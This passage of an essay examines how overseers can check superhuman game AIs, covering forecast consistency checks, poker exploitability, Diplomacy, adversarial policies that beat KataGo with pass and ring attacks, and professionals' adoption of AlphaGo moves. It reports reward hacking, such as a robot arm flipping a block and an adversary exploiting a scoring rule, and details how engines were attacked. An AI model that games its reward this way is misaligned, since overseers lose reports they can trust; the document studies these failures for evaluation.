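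Fluri and colleagues applied the same idea to forecasts, where the right answer may not be known for years. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. In 10.9% of cases, the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Telling the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%. But its answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less consistent, and it did no better on a check based on Bayes' rule, which it already failed more than half the time. Training a system to pass one consistency check may therefore not improve its other answers.

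In a 2024 follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues automated such checks and compared the results with what later happened. Forecasters that contradicted themselves less tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing systems before the outcomes are known, although a correlation across forecasters can't show that any particular forecast is right.

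An engine that rated every chess position a draw would pass all four of the chess checks. More realistically, an engine may misjudge a position and its mirror image in the same way. Exploits can be consistent too. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block would have earned the same reward for doing so anywhere on the table, so comparing those rewards would not have revealed the exploit.

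## Tests against opponents who look for weaknesses

An engine can be consistent and still lose to an opponent who has found a weakness in its play. Its record against ordinary opponents may not reveal the weakness, because they try to play well and don't look for the one kind of position the engine can't handle. An overseer learns more from opponents who have a reason to look for weaknesses, and most from a program trained only to find them.

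### What a winning record proves

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. This player gains an average of 0.25 points a round against an opponent who always plays scissors, which would look impressive after a few hundred rounds, but loses an average of 0.25 points a round to an opponent who always plays paper.

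*Exploitability* measures the worst case. For a strategy σ in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

E(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ),

where u(σ, τ) is the average payoff of σ against an opposing strategy τ, and v is the payoff that perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. The rock-heavy player averages 0.25 against constant scissors, 0 against constant rock and −0.25 against constant paper, and no mixture of the three does more damage than constant paper. The exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

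In rock-paper-scissors, playing each option a third of the time has zero exploitability, but it only breaks even against an opponent who always plays scissors. An overseer who will only ever face that opponent should prefer a more exploitable strategy that beats it, such as always playing rock.

When an attacker wins, exploitability must be at least as large as the attacker's gain, but a failed attack proves much less because a better attacker might succeed. Showing that exploitability is low requires calculating the best possible response, which is feasible in small games but not in Go.

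### Why big bets had a bad name

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two hidden cards and may bet any number of chips up to all they have. Perfect play must include some bluffs, or opponents would fold to every bet. A strategy with zero exploitability bluffs just often enough that the opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. In a game like this, such a strategy is part of what game theorists call an equilibrium.

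A simplified version of the last bet shows why the size of the bet matters. The pot holds $100. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the opponent has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. If the bet is $100, a call wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 otherwise, so calling breaks even when a third of the bets are bluffs. If the bet is $1,000, a call wins $1,100 or loses $1,000, and the break-even share of bluffs rises to 48%. In general, the break-even share is B / (P + 2B) for a bet of B into a pot of P.

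To keep bluffs from being profitable, the opponent also has to call the small bet half the time and the large bet one time in eleven. When both sides play this way, an unbeatable hand earns an average of $150 with the small bet and about $191 with the large one, so big bets are better here, provided the bettor mixes in the right number of bluffs.

Now suppose that three-quarters of the bets are bluffs. An opponent who always calls gains an average of $125 per bet if the bets are $100, and $575 if they are $1,000. At the other extreme, a player who makes the large bet only with unbeatable hands will see the opponent fold every time, and earns no more than the $100 already in the pot. Large bets magnify the cost of bad judgement, so it isn't surprising that professionals had come to associate them with weak players. (The model also assumes that the opponent never holds the best hand. Where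 that is possible, a huge bet is riskier, which is one reason why overbets suit some situations and not others.)

### Libratus and the professionals

Libratus, the program that changed professionals' minds, played four specialists in this form of poker in January 2017. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how it worked. Libratus played simulated hands against itself and tracked how much better each alternative would have done at each decision, a quantity called "regret". It then chose the alternatives with the most regret more often. Averaged over enough hands, this procedure approaches an equilibrium, but only for a simplified game that groups similar hands and bet sizes together. Later in a real hand, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy as it played. It used no records of human play, and it mostly didn't try to exploit particular opponents'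 habits, because doing so would have made it exploitable too.

Humans usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Brown recalls that Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, and a professional with the second-best possible hand might then think for five minutes.

Libratus won $1,766,250 in chips over 20 days and 120,000 hands, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 0.147 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. If the hands are independent, luck would produce such a result in only about 2 of every 10,000 matches between equal players.

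The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, divided mostly according to how well each of them did, and after each day's play they received a record of every hand Libratus had held. Communications of the ACM reported that their basic strategy was to find the program's weaknesses. But each night Libratus calculated better replies to the bet sizes that the professionals had used most among those far from the sizes in its own plan. Because its strategy changed during the 20 days of play, the professionals' failure to beat it is good evidence for the program but weaker evidence for the strategy it started with.

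The match also doesn't show how exploitable Libratus was. The game has about 10^161 decision points, too many for four people to calculate a best response to its strategy. Brown and Sandholm could calculate best responses in smaller versions of poker, where they compared methods of working out the end of a hand. An "unsafe" method assumed that the opponent had played as expected up to that point. It cut exploitability from 91 to 6 thousandths of a big blind per hand in one game, but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. "Safe" methods, which stop the opponent from gaining by steering the hand to that point, reduced exploitability in all three games tested. Poker programmers had avoided safe methods because earlier versions did worse in head-to-head play.

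A version of Libratus shows the same conflict. Its basic strategy lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous champion program, by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand. After its makers deleted actions it rarely took, it won by 18 thousandths. The margins of error are too wide to be sure the change helped, but Brown and Sandholm report that such deletions generally help against opponents that don't adapt. The deletions also make a program more predictable, and so more exploitable.

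The match tested a whole strategy, and nobody measured how much of the margin came from overbets. The case for overbets also rests on the equilibrium argument, which a professional can check without trusting Libratus. According to Brown, who built Libratus and is not a neutral source, overbetting was one of the main things the professionals said they would do more of, and it has become much more common at high stakes. He also says that professionals now train with bots, so their continued use of overbets is not entirely independent evidence.

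In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker, also with the help of overbets. It often made another play with a bad reputation, the "donk bet", in which a player who only called in one round of betting opens the next with a bet. Pluribus won about 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25 thousandths, which is much less conclusive than the Libratus result. With more than two players, even an equilibrium strategy can lose money, because one opponent's change of strategy can hurt the player using it while helping another opponent. Pluribus therefore had no worst-case guarantee to approximate, and the case for its unusual plays depends more on who it played.

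### A naval Germany

The same problem is more acute in Diplomacy, where seven players control European powers before the First World War and reveal their orders simultaneously. In the version that Meta's Diplodocus played, players can't talk to each other, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

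Its naval opening as Germany, which left the border with France exposed, was part of this success. Fleets are nearly useless for defending Germany, and the plan was to take Scandinavia before anyone attacked from the west.

Whether the naval opening is good for Germany depends on how often France attacks. For illustration, suppose it earns Germany 30% of the points when France stays away and 5% when France attacks, while a conventional opening earns 18% either way. The naval opening is then better as long as France attacks in fewer than 48% of games. A tournament can show that the opening does well against the players who entered, but it becomes the worse choice if French players learn to attack more often than that.

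Whether the French players would learn to attack depends on whether holding back is a mistake. Those who, on Zijlstra's account, saw no threat in a German fleet may have been wrong to hold back, since they missed an easy attack. But holding back could also be sensible if France does better by using its armies elsewhere. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, comments on a game in which an earlier program also built two fleets as Germany. He calls this "hyper-aggressive" but a good way to indicate one's intentions when players can't talk, particularly after England and France had started fighting. On this reading, the fleets give France good reason to believe that Germany is going north.

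The opening is closer to a discovery if Goff is right, but opponent-specific if French players would do better by attacking. Germany's results alone can't settle this, but strong players could by repeatedly attacking as France and comparing France's results with those from games in which it didn't attack.

Zijlstra adopted part of Diplodocus's style. When under attack, he now pushes for areas that are easy to hold, such as Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula, instead of prioritizing his home territory. He says this helped him match the program's performance for much of one tournament, which is some evidence that the idea works for other players, although he was still playing in the same community. He also looks for an early alliance with France when playing Germany. He suspects the full naval opening would raise his average, but he doesn't use it because he hates the idea of throwing away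 a game he would otherwise have done well in.

Diplodocus maximises its average score, while Zijlstra also wants to avoid disasters. An opening that scores higher on average but sometimes collapses can therefore be an improvement by the program's objective and not by his. One of three experts who assessed the programs for *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) made the related complaint that one version of Diplodocus committed itself to alliances regardless of which players were willing to work with it. Another expert thought that version was the strongest.

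### Training a program to beat KataGo

Go has two players, no luck and a clear winner, so none of these complications arise. It also has a superhuman engine, KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to find KataGo's weaknesses automatically.

Their method resembles the self-play that produced KataGo, with some important changes:

- **A fixed opponent.** The attacking program, or adversary, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learns only from its own moves.
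- **A model of KataGo's replies.** When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict what KataGo will do. It can run this network on any position but can't look inside it.
- **Gradually harder games.** The adversary begins against early, weak versions of KataGo, then meets later ones, and finally faces versions that search more.

A new program that beat KataGo might simply be better at Go. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether weak humans could beat their adversaries, even though the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats strong humans. A co-author who was a novice at Go beat the adversaries by hand. One adversary later played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

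The first adversary relied on a scoring rule. When humans finish a game, they agree which stones are as good as captured and remove them before counting. Computer Go normally counts every stone left on the board as alive. The adversary secured one corner and scattered hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Because of the scattered stones, most of KataGo's territory didn't count. KataGo had predicted a win by about 134 points but lost by about 86. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

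Many Go players would say that KataGo had really won those games. Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched off the features that make KataGo play by human conventions, and that its developers had trained it on these rules. Tony Wang added in an online discussion that KataGo could detect that passing would lead to a forced loss, but that with little search it didn't do so in time. Under these rules, then, the error was KataGo's. But the adversary's wins look a lot like reward hacking. Anyone who had tried to train a strong Go player by rewarding a program for beating KataGo would have got one that scored almost perfectly but lost to beginners.

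Wang and colleagues easily repaired this weakness by stopping KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version.

### The ring

The new adversary won by capturing stones, without relying on the scoring rule. It starts by making a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until the ring can't be saved. Typically, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

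More search helped less than one might expect. The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of 2022. A "visit" is one trial continuation in the search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues chose five positions from games KataGo had lost, each with a winning move still available. When they gave KataGo a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

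These results set a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. A perfect player who takes each colour equally often is sure to win at least half the games. If the adversary wins 97.3% of games when colours are split evenly, KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

Changing the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but changed nothing important in the game, could drastically alter KataGo's evaluation. This is a failed consistency check, but nobody would have known to try it before the attack showed that the ring mattered.

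Other engines had the same weakness. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman engines from other developers. Those rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these engines. An overseer who used one of them to check KataGo's evaluation of a ring could easily have received the same wrong answer twice.

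Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. So the attack is a general idea that a person can learn, rather than a single memorised sequence of moves. It is also highly opponent-specific, since it works very well against these engines but badly against a human beginner.

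### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started some of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a ring attack was under way. FAR AI reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

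In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences. The first was the one KataGo's developers were already using. In the second, an adversary and a version of KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new engine built around a vision transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of the board to each other directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, and its main developer had suggested that the network might judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones.

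| Engine attacked | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Ring, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
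| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network's input includes the moves that the rule forbids.

Each defence worked against the attacks used to train it. After every round of the arms race, KataGo could beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time with a modest search. But the next adversary found another kind of ring, with a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside it. Humans see only slight differences between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings, but not that rings in general can be captured.

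The defences did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits, already enough for superhuman play, but hardly any at 4,096. At 65,536 visits, the ring attack on the December 2023 network succeeded in only 27% of games, according to FAR AI. But the attackers still needed much less computing power than had gone into the engines they beat, with the fresh attacker using less than 5% as much and the final attacker 26%.

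The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which both sides share the same misconceptions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to reach an equilibrium more directly, but they did not test either on Go.

The newest network tested dates from May 2024. KataGo was still improving in May 2026, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5, and its current networks may well resist these attacks. But by May 2024, about 17 months of training against ring attacks had not made it safe from new ones, so an overseer would need a new attempt to break the current version before assuming that the problem is gone. Switching to transformers, which KataGo now supports, probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

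Shin Jinseo beat KataGo in July 2026 by playing good Go with a head start, not by looking for weaknesses. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that his two-stone handicap was worth about 17 points and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours. In the second game, Shin chose a long corner sequence that left less of the board to fight over, then protected his lead. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without a chaotic fight in the middle. Pelrine, by contrast, gave his AI opponent a much larger head start and won by playing a kind of Go that would fail against a person.

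### Does a rare blind spot matter?

KataGo had a weakness that a beginner could understand, even though Go has about as clear an objective as any task and KataGo is about as far above human level as any engine. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. If a weakness makes an engine lose one ordinary game in 10,000, it won't show up in a tournament, but an opponent who can steer the game towards it will win nearly every time.

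One could reply that such positions hardly ever arise between players who are trying to play well, so almost all of KataGo's advice is unaffected. KataGo's main developer says that ring-shaped groups are normally very rare. The adversary's games are also abnormal from the start. In one that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The reply seems right for a player comparing two ordinary opening moves, and for researchers who use KataGo to judge human games.

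This reply is less convincing when the strategy is itself strange and leads to unusual positions, because it then doesn't matter how rarely those positions occur in normal play. The reply also fails if anyone is selecting for KataGo's errors, whether deliberately, as Pelrine did, or by training another AI to score well against it.

An overseer can test a move by starting games from the position after it and training an adversary to win from there, then doing the same for the conventional alternative. If the adversary learns to win after the strange move but not after the conventional one, the engine probably overrated the strange move. If it can't learn to win after either, the overseer has learned that an adversary with this much computing power couldn't refute the strange move. The rules of Go determine the result of each game, so this check doesn't depend on the engine's own evaluation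 of the move it proposed.

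## The record in Go: which AI moves experts adopted and which they dropped

Go professionals have played AI moves against one another since 2016, with titles and prize money at stake. Anyone who could refute a popular AI move would win games, so a move that stays in use for years has faced many opponents looking for its weaknesses. But professionals now prepare with the same few engines, so they may also agree on a move simply because those engines recommend it.

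### The early 3-3 invasion

Players usually open in the corners, where surrounding territory takes the fewest stones. A stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges, leaves room for the opponent to take the corner by playing underneath it on the 3-3 point. Players have always known this invasion, but they used to consider it a mistake early in the game. The strategy blog resigning in sente (2021) attributes this to the old standard sequence, in which the invader gets the corner and keeps the initiative, but the opponent gets a solid wall that seals the invader in. Such a wall gives its owner "influence", an advantage in later fights nearby, which is worth most when the board is nearly empty.

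Around New Year 2017, an improved AlphaGo played 60 fast games online under the name Master, mostly against top professionals, and won them all. It invaded early at the 3-3 point in only two of those games. Michael Redmond, quoted by the American Go Association, says the invasion was still shocking because it went against what every professional knew. AlphaGo then played 50 games against itself and made the invasion about 40 times, whenever there was no urgent fighting elsewhere.

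DeepMind (2017) explained that AlphaGo's invasion differs from the old one by leaving out the last few exchanges of the standard sequence. Those exchanges make the corner safe, but they also complete the opponent's wall. Without them, the invader's stones are slightly less secure, but the invader can either escape along the side or finish the old sequence later, and the opponent can't prevent both. The invader therefore takes the territory and concedes only moderate influence. Experts had judged the old sequence correctly but wrongly concluded from it that the first move was bad.

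At least one professional had tried the new version in an official game by April 2017, but opinion took longer to settle. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* describes a period when some players thought the invasion should be the first choice against a 4-4 stone and that the usual approach from outside had been a mistake. Others were experimenting with ignoring the invasion. The article warned that it was too early to give up on the 4-4 point.

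Professionals still play on the 4-4 point, and the early 3-3 invasion is now an ordinary reply. The invasion has also produced new theory. In July 2026, when Shin Jinseo needed a win to stay in his handicap match against KataGo, he chose what 羊城晚报 calls "Mi's flying dagger", a long and difficult sequence that begins with the invasion and is named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting.

Whether a player should give the opponent influence also depends on how well the player can reduce it later. DeepMind describes another line in which AlphaGo let White become strong and influential in exchange for four points of territory at the side. Most players would have rejected this trade immediately. AlphaGo kept White's stones separated and slowly wore down their influence from above and below. The old advice might still be right for a player who can copy the first few moves but not the rest.

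### Shoulder hits

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that players now accept Move 37, AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line, as reasonable, and that it has become part of Go knowledge. He isn't a neutral witness, but early shoulder hits are much more common in professional games than before 2016. Most are played below the fifth line, since few positions call for one that high.

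A shoulder hit gives up territory near the edge for influence towards the centre, while the 3-3 invasion does the reverse. AlphaGo favoured both moves, so professionals had to work out what made each exchange good in its own position, because having undervalued territory or influence in general couldn't explain both preferences.

One traditional method for doing this, called *tewari*, doesn't need an engine. Stones don't move once played, so without captures, different orders of the same moves lead to the same position. A player can rearrange a strange sequence so that it begins with familiar moves, then judge whether each remaining exchange helped or hurt. If the rearranged sequence contains an exchange that everyone agrees is bad for Black, the original was probably bad for Black too. DeepMind's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on the self-play games, uses tewari to explain why AlphaGo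 avoided a natural-looking defence of the corner. The defence would have gained considerable territory but left one of Black's stones inefficiently placed.

Tewari is independent of AlphaGo, but it relies on existing theory to judge the individual exchanges. It can show that a surprising sequence follows from what players already believe. It is much less helpful when the engine's moves contradict those beliefs.

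### The joseki that AlphaGo Zero found and dropped

A *joseki* is a standard sequence of corner moves that players consider fair to both sides. AlphaGo learned from human games before it began self-play, so its use of human joseki is weak evidence of how good they are. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, started from the rules alone. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

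Silver says that over a longer, 40-day training run, AlphaGo Zero discovered the joseki that humans play. It later dropped some of them, including one that answers an approach to the corner with a "knight's move pincer", in favor of sequences that humans didn't know. Professionals studied these sequences, and some became standard in top-level play.

AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of human joseki is good evidence for them, because it couldn't have copied them. It later dropped some, but this is weaker evidence against the ones it dropped. AlphaGo Zero was stronger by then and may have found real flaws. But a self-play program also abandons a sequence when it rates another slightly higher, and it then plays few more games that could correct a mistaken rating. Some of the discarded joseki may be nearly as good as their replacements.

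The same is probably true of some openings that professionals have abandoned. In the Mini-Chinese, which was very popular before AlphaGo, Black approaches one of White's corners and then extends back towards one of Black's own. This makes a loose framework along the side, and Black hopes to profit by attacking if White invades. Engines tend to find comfortable ways for White to play against it, and it is now uncommon in professional games. Nobody has proved that the Mini-Chinese loses, but if an engine rates another opening half a point better, a professional has little reason to play it.

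### Why AlphaGo gave away points

AlphaGo played slack moves in the endgame, and any strong amateur could see that some of them lost a point or two. These moves were an artifact of how AlphaGo was rewarded. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes a single reward at the end of the game, for winning or losing.

Suppose the engine expects to win by *m* points, but the final margin could vary around this with a standard deviation of *s*. If the possible margins follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning is roughly

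P(win) = Φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The engine can increase this chance by raising *m* or by lowering *s*. Here are three possible moves in an invented endgame:

| Move | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack but safe | 3 | 1 | 99.87% |
| Normal | 8 | 3 | 99.62% |
| Greedy | 12 | 9 | 90.9% |

AlphaGo would choose the slack move, giving up five points to raise its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. If every move were certain to win, its objective would give it no reason to prefer any of them, and it might give up points without improving its chance of winning.

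An engine that maximizes its chance of winning will take more risks when it is behind. If its expected loss is 8 points with a standard deviation of 3, its chance of winning is 0.4%. A reckless move that increases the expected loss to 12 points but raises the standard deviation to 9 increases that chance to 9%. This is probably why some of AlphaGo's moves looked so bad after it fell behind in the fourth game against Lee Sedol.

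KataGo's training rewards points as well as winning, but the reward for points is smaller. Suppose each point of expected margin counts as much as 0.1 percentage points of winning chance. The slack move then scores 99.87 + 0.3 = 100.17, the normal move 99.62 + 0.8 = 100.42, and the greedy move 90.9 + 1.2 = 92.1, so the engine plays the normal move. It would make the same choice here with any bonus between about 0.05 and 2.2 percentage points per point. An engine that maximized only the margin would choose the greedy move and lose one game in eleven. KataGo's actual bonus shrinks as the margin grows, and winning still matters most.

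KataGo, which was trained on points as well as wins, plays far fewer slack moves than AlphaGo but still invades at the 3-3 point, so the slack moves depended on a detail of AlphaGo's reward. This suggests that an overseer could test a system's habits by training a second system with the same definition of success but a slightly different objective, and seeing which habits remain. The test won't expose every flaw. Leela Zero was trained on wins alone, yet both it and KataGo failed to respond to the danger to their ring-shaped groups, probably because both had learned by self-play.

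Human professionals also play safe when they are ahead, so the idea behind the AI's slack moves wasn't new to them. But a human who gives up five points can't be nearly as sure as the AI of winning without them.

### How much did professional play change?

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, measured the change in joseki using 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They extracted the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play began, then compared how often players used each pattern before and after February 2017, when professionals first had access to a strong engine, Leela.

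The pattern that became the most popular rose from about 0% of the total before 2017 to 18.7%. Four of the five most common patterns after 2017 had previously been rare, while the earlier favourites quickly went out of use. Players also concentrated on fewer patterns. The four most common had accounted for 8–13% of the total for about 15 years, and their share then rose to as much as 37%.

Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns:

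H = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If players used *n* patterns equally often, the index H would be 1/n, so its rise from about 0.005 to 0.05 is like going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

The strongest players changed most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players are better at understanding an unexplained recommendation and handling the moves that follow. Their greater adoption of the new patterns is mild evidence that the patterns are good, since strong players are best placed to recognise bad ones. But the difference could equally mean that stronger players study more with engines.

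The paper also finds, based on engine win rates, that the new patterns leave the two players' chances closer to equal. Players had used engines to choose these patterns, so it is not surprising that an engine rated them as more balanced. The study also has no comparison group, but the shares had been stable for so long that engines are the obvious explanation for the sudden change in 2017.

AI's effect on openings looks less revolutionary over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, mainly by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Some rare openings came back, and diversity rose moderately from a low in 2012. Beheim found no major new family of openings, even when comparing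 the first 50 moves.

These results are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues because the first two moves usually show which corner points the players choose, while an eight-move pattern shows how they fight over one corner. Professionals continued to start on the same points but changed what they did next. Beheim takes this stability as evidence that engines trained without human games largely choose the same starting moves as human players. That is reassuring about human expertise, and it makes the engines more credible where their moves differ from human practice.

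### A trend that started before AlphaGo

It is tempting to attribute every change since 2016 to AI. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, give a reason for caution. They measured the "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026, meaning how far the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another. For each position, they did the following:

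1. KataGo estimated which player would end up owning each point.
2. They added a stone at a random empty point and recorded how the estimates changed, then repeated this many times.
3. They built a network linking groups of stones and contested areas whose estimates changed together, with stronger links for those close to each other.
4. They summarised the network by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of links, which is high when many parts of the board are strongly connected.

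Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise began around the time of early search programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs still needed large handicaps to beat professionals, who had little reason to copy them. Something else, such as changes in how human players trained or whom they played, may have started the trend, and AlphaGo may then have accelerated it.

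Beginners' games have the most tension, because beginners get into messy local fights, and tension falls as amateurs improve, so it does not measure quality. Professionals' games after 2016 are closer to engine games in tension and in the number of captured stones. But modern professionals also play slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones than earlier professionals did, whereas games from computer tournaments show the opposite tendencies. KataGo also supplied the estimates used to calculate tension. Cerioli and colleagues checked these against Leela Zero, but Leela Zero has the same ring weakness as KataGo.

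### Fashions among human experts

Professionals also adopted radical new openings long before they had engines to copy. In the autumn of 1933, two young players in Japan, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, launched a style called *shinfuseki*, or "new opening". People now usually describe it as favouring speed and the centre of the board over slower play in the corners and along the sides. It was controversial at first, but many professionals and amateurs took it up.

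Beheim finds that many shinfuseki openings died out after the Second World War and that all but a few had disappeared by the early 1990s. The early 3-3 invasion has been popular for nearly ten years, but the history of shinfuseki suggests that this is too short a time to tell whether it will last.

But we can't infer that the abandoned openings were bad. Komi, the points White receives for moving second, became standard only around 1950. White then had less need to play aggressively, and Black had to play less defensively. Some of the openings may have suited the old rules better. Rapley (2025), in *Shinfuseki*, argues that the movement built on other players' earlier experiments, and that it mattered less for its particular moves than for making players feel free to experiment. On this account, a fashion can improve expert practice even if most of its moves disappear.

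A move can also disappear because of one person's opinion. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a certain eighth move became increasingly popular among professionals and had a respectable record. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the most revered players of the century, called it poor, and Beheim reports that it disappeared from professional play soon afterwards. Go Seigen may well have been right, but players didn't wait for the results to show it, and an engine that beats everybody has even more prestige than he had.

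### How much does adoption prove?

Tournament results can quickly reveal that a move is very bad, but a slightly bad move takes much longer to detect. Choi and colleagues found eligible corner patterns in 52,507 games over 19 years, or about 2,800 a year. A pattern with a share of 18.7% would appear in about 520 games a year, and the standard error of its win rate over one year would be 0.5/√520, or about 2.2 percentage points. If the pattern reduced a player's chance of winning by two points, detecting the drop with any confidence would take about five years of results, even ignoring differences in the players' strength. Engine estimates for rival joseki often differ by less than two points, so professionals who switched within a year or two can't have relied on results alone.

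Professionals relied on analysis, much of it from engines. Suppose they adopt 90% of the good moves that engines recommend and 80% of the bad ones. Adoption then multiplies the odds that a move is good by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If competition later eliminates half of the bad moves they adopted, survival multiplies the original odds by 90/40, or 2.25. Survival is therefore useful evidence, but far from conclusive. Competition is least likely to eliminate a bad move if every engine misjudges it in the same way, as several did with rings.

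The earliest adoptions are better evidence. In the first half of 2017, few professionals had an engine close to AlphaGo's strength, so those who tried the 3-3 invasion had to work much of it out from game records. Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017) says that the Master games did influence many leading players, including Ke Jie, then the world number one. But players could not consult AlphaGo when an opponent replied differently.

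It also matters whether players can explain the moves they have adopted, and Michelle Kim's 2026 article for MIT Technology Review suggests that they often can't (reproduced in Griffin 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*). Kim Chae-young, one of the top female professionals, told her that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling, an intuition." Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said that top players can imitate the moves but haven't been able to work out the general principles behind them. Lee Sedol complained that copying from an answer key is no longer art.

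The article also cites a 2022 Korean study in which Shin's moves matched AI's 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%. These figures don't measure how much players copy AI, because many moves in Go are obvious to humans and engines alike. A better measure would compare the same players' match rates before and after they had engines.

When players can give a reason for a move, others can test the reason. Players explain the 3-3 invasion by saying that the old sequence strengthened the opponent's wall unnecessarily, and anyone can check this by comparing the final positions of the old and new sequences. If professionals play a move only because KataGo recommends it, their choice adds no evidence beyond KataGo's evaluation, however many of them play it.

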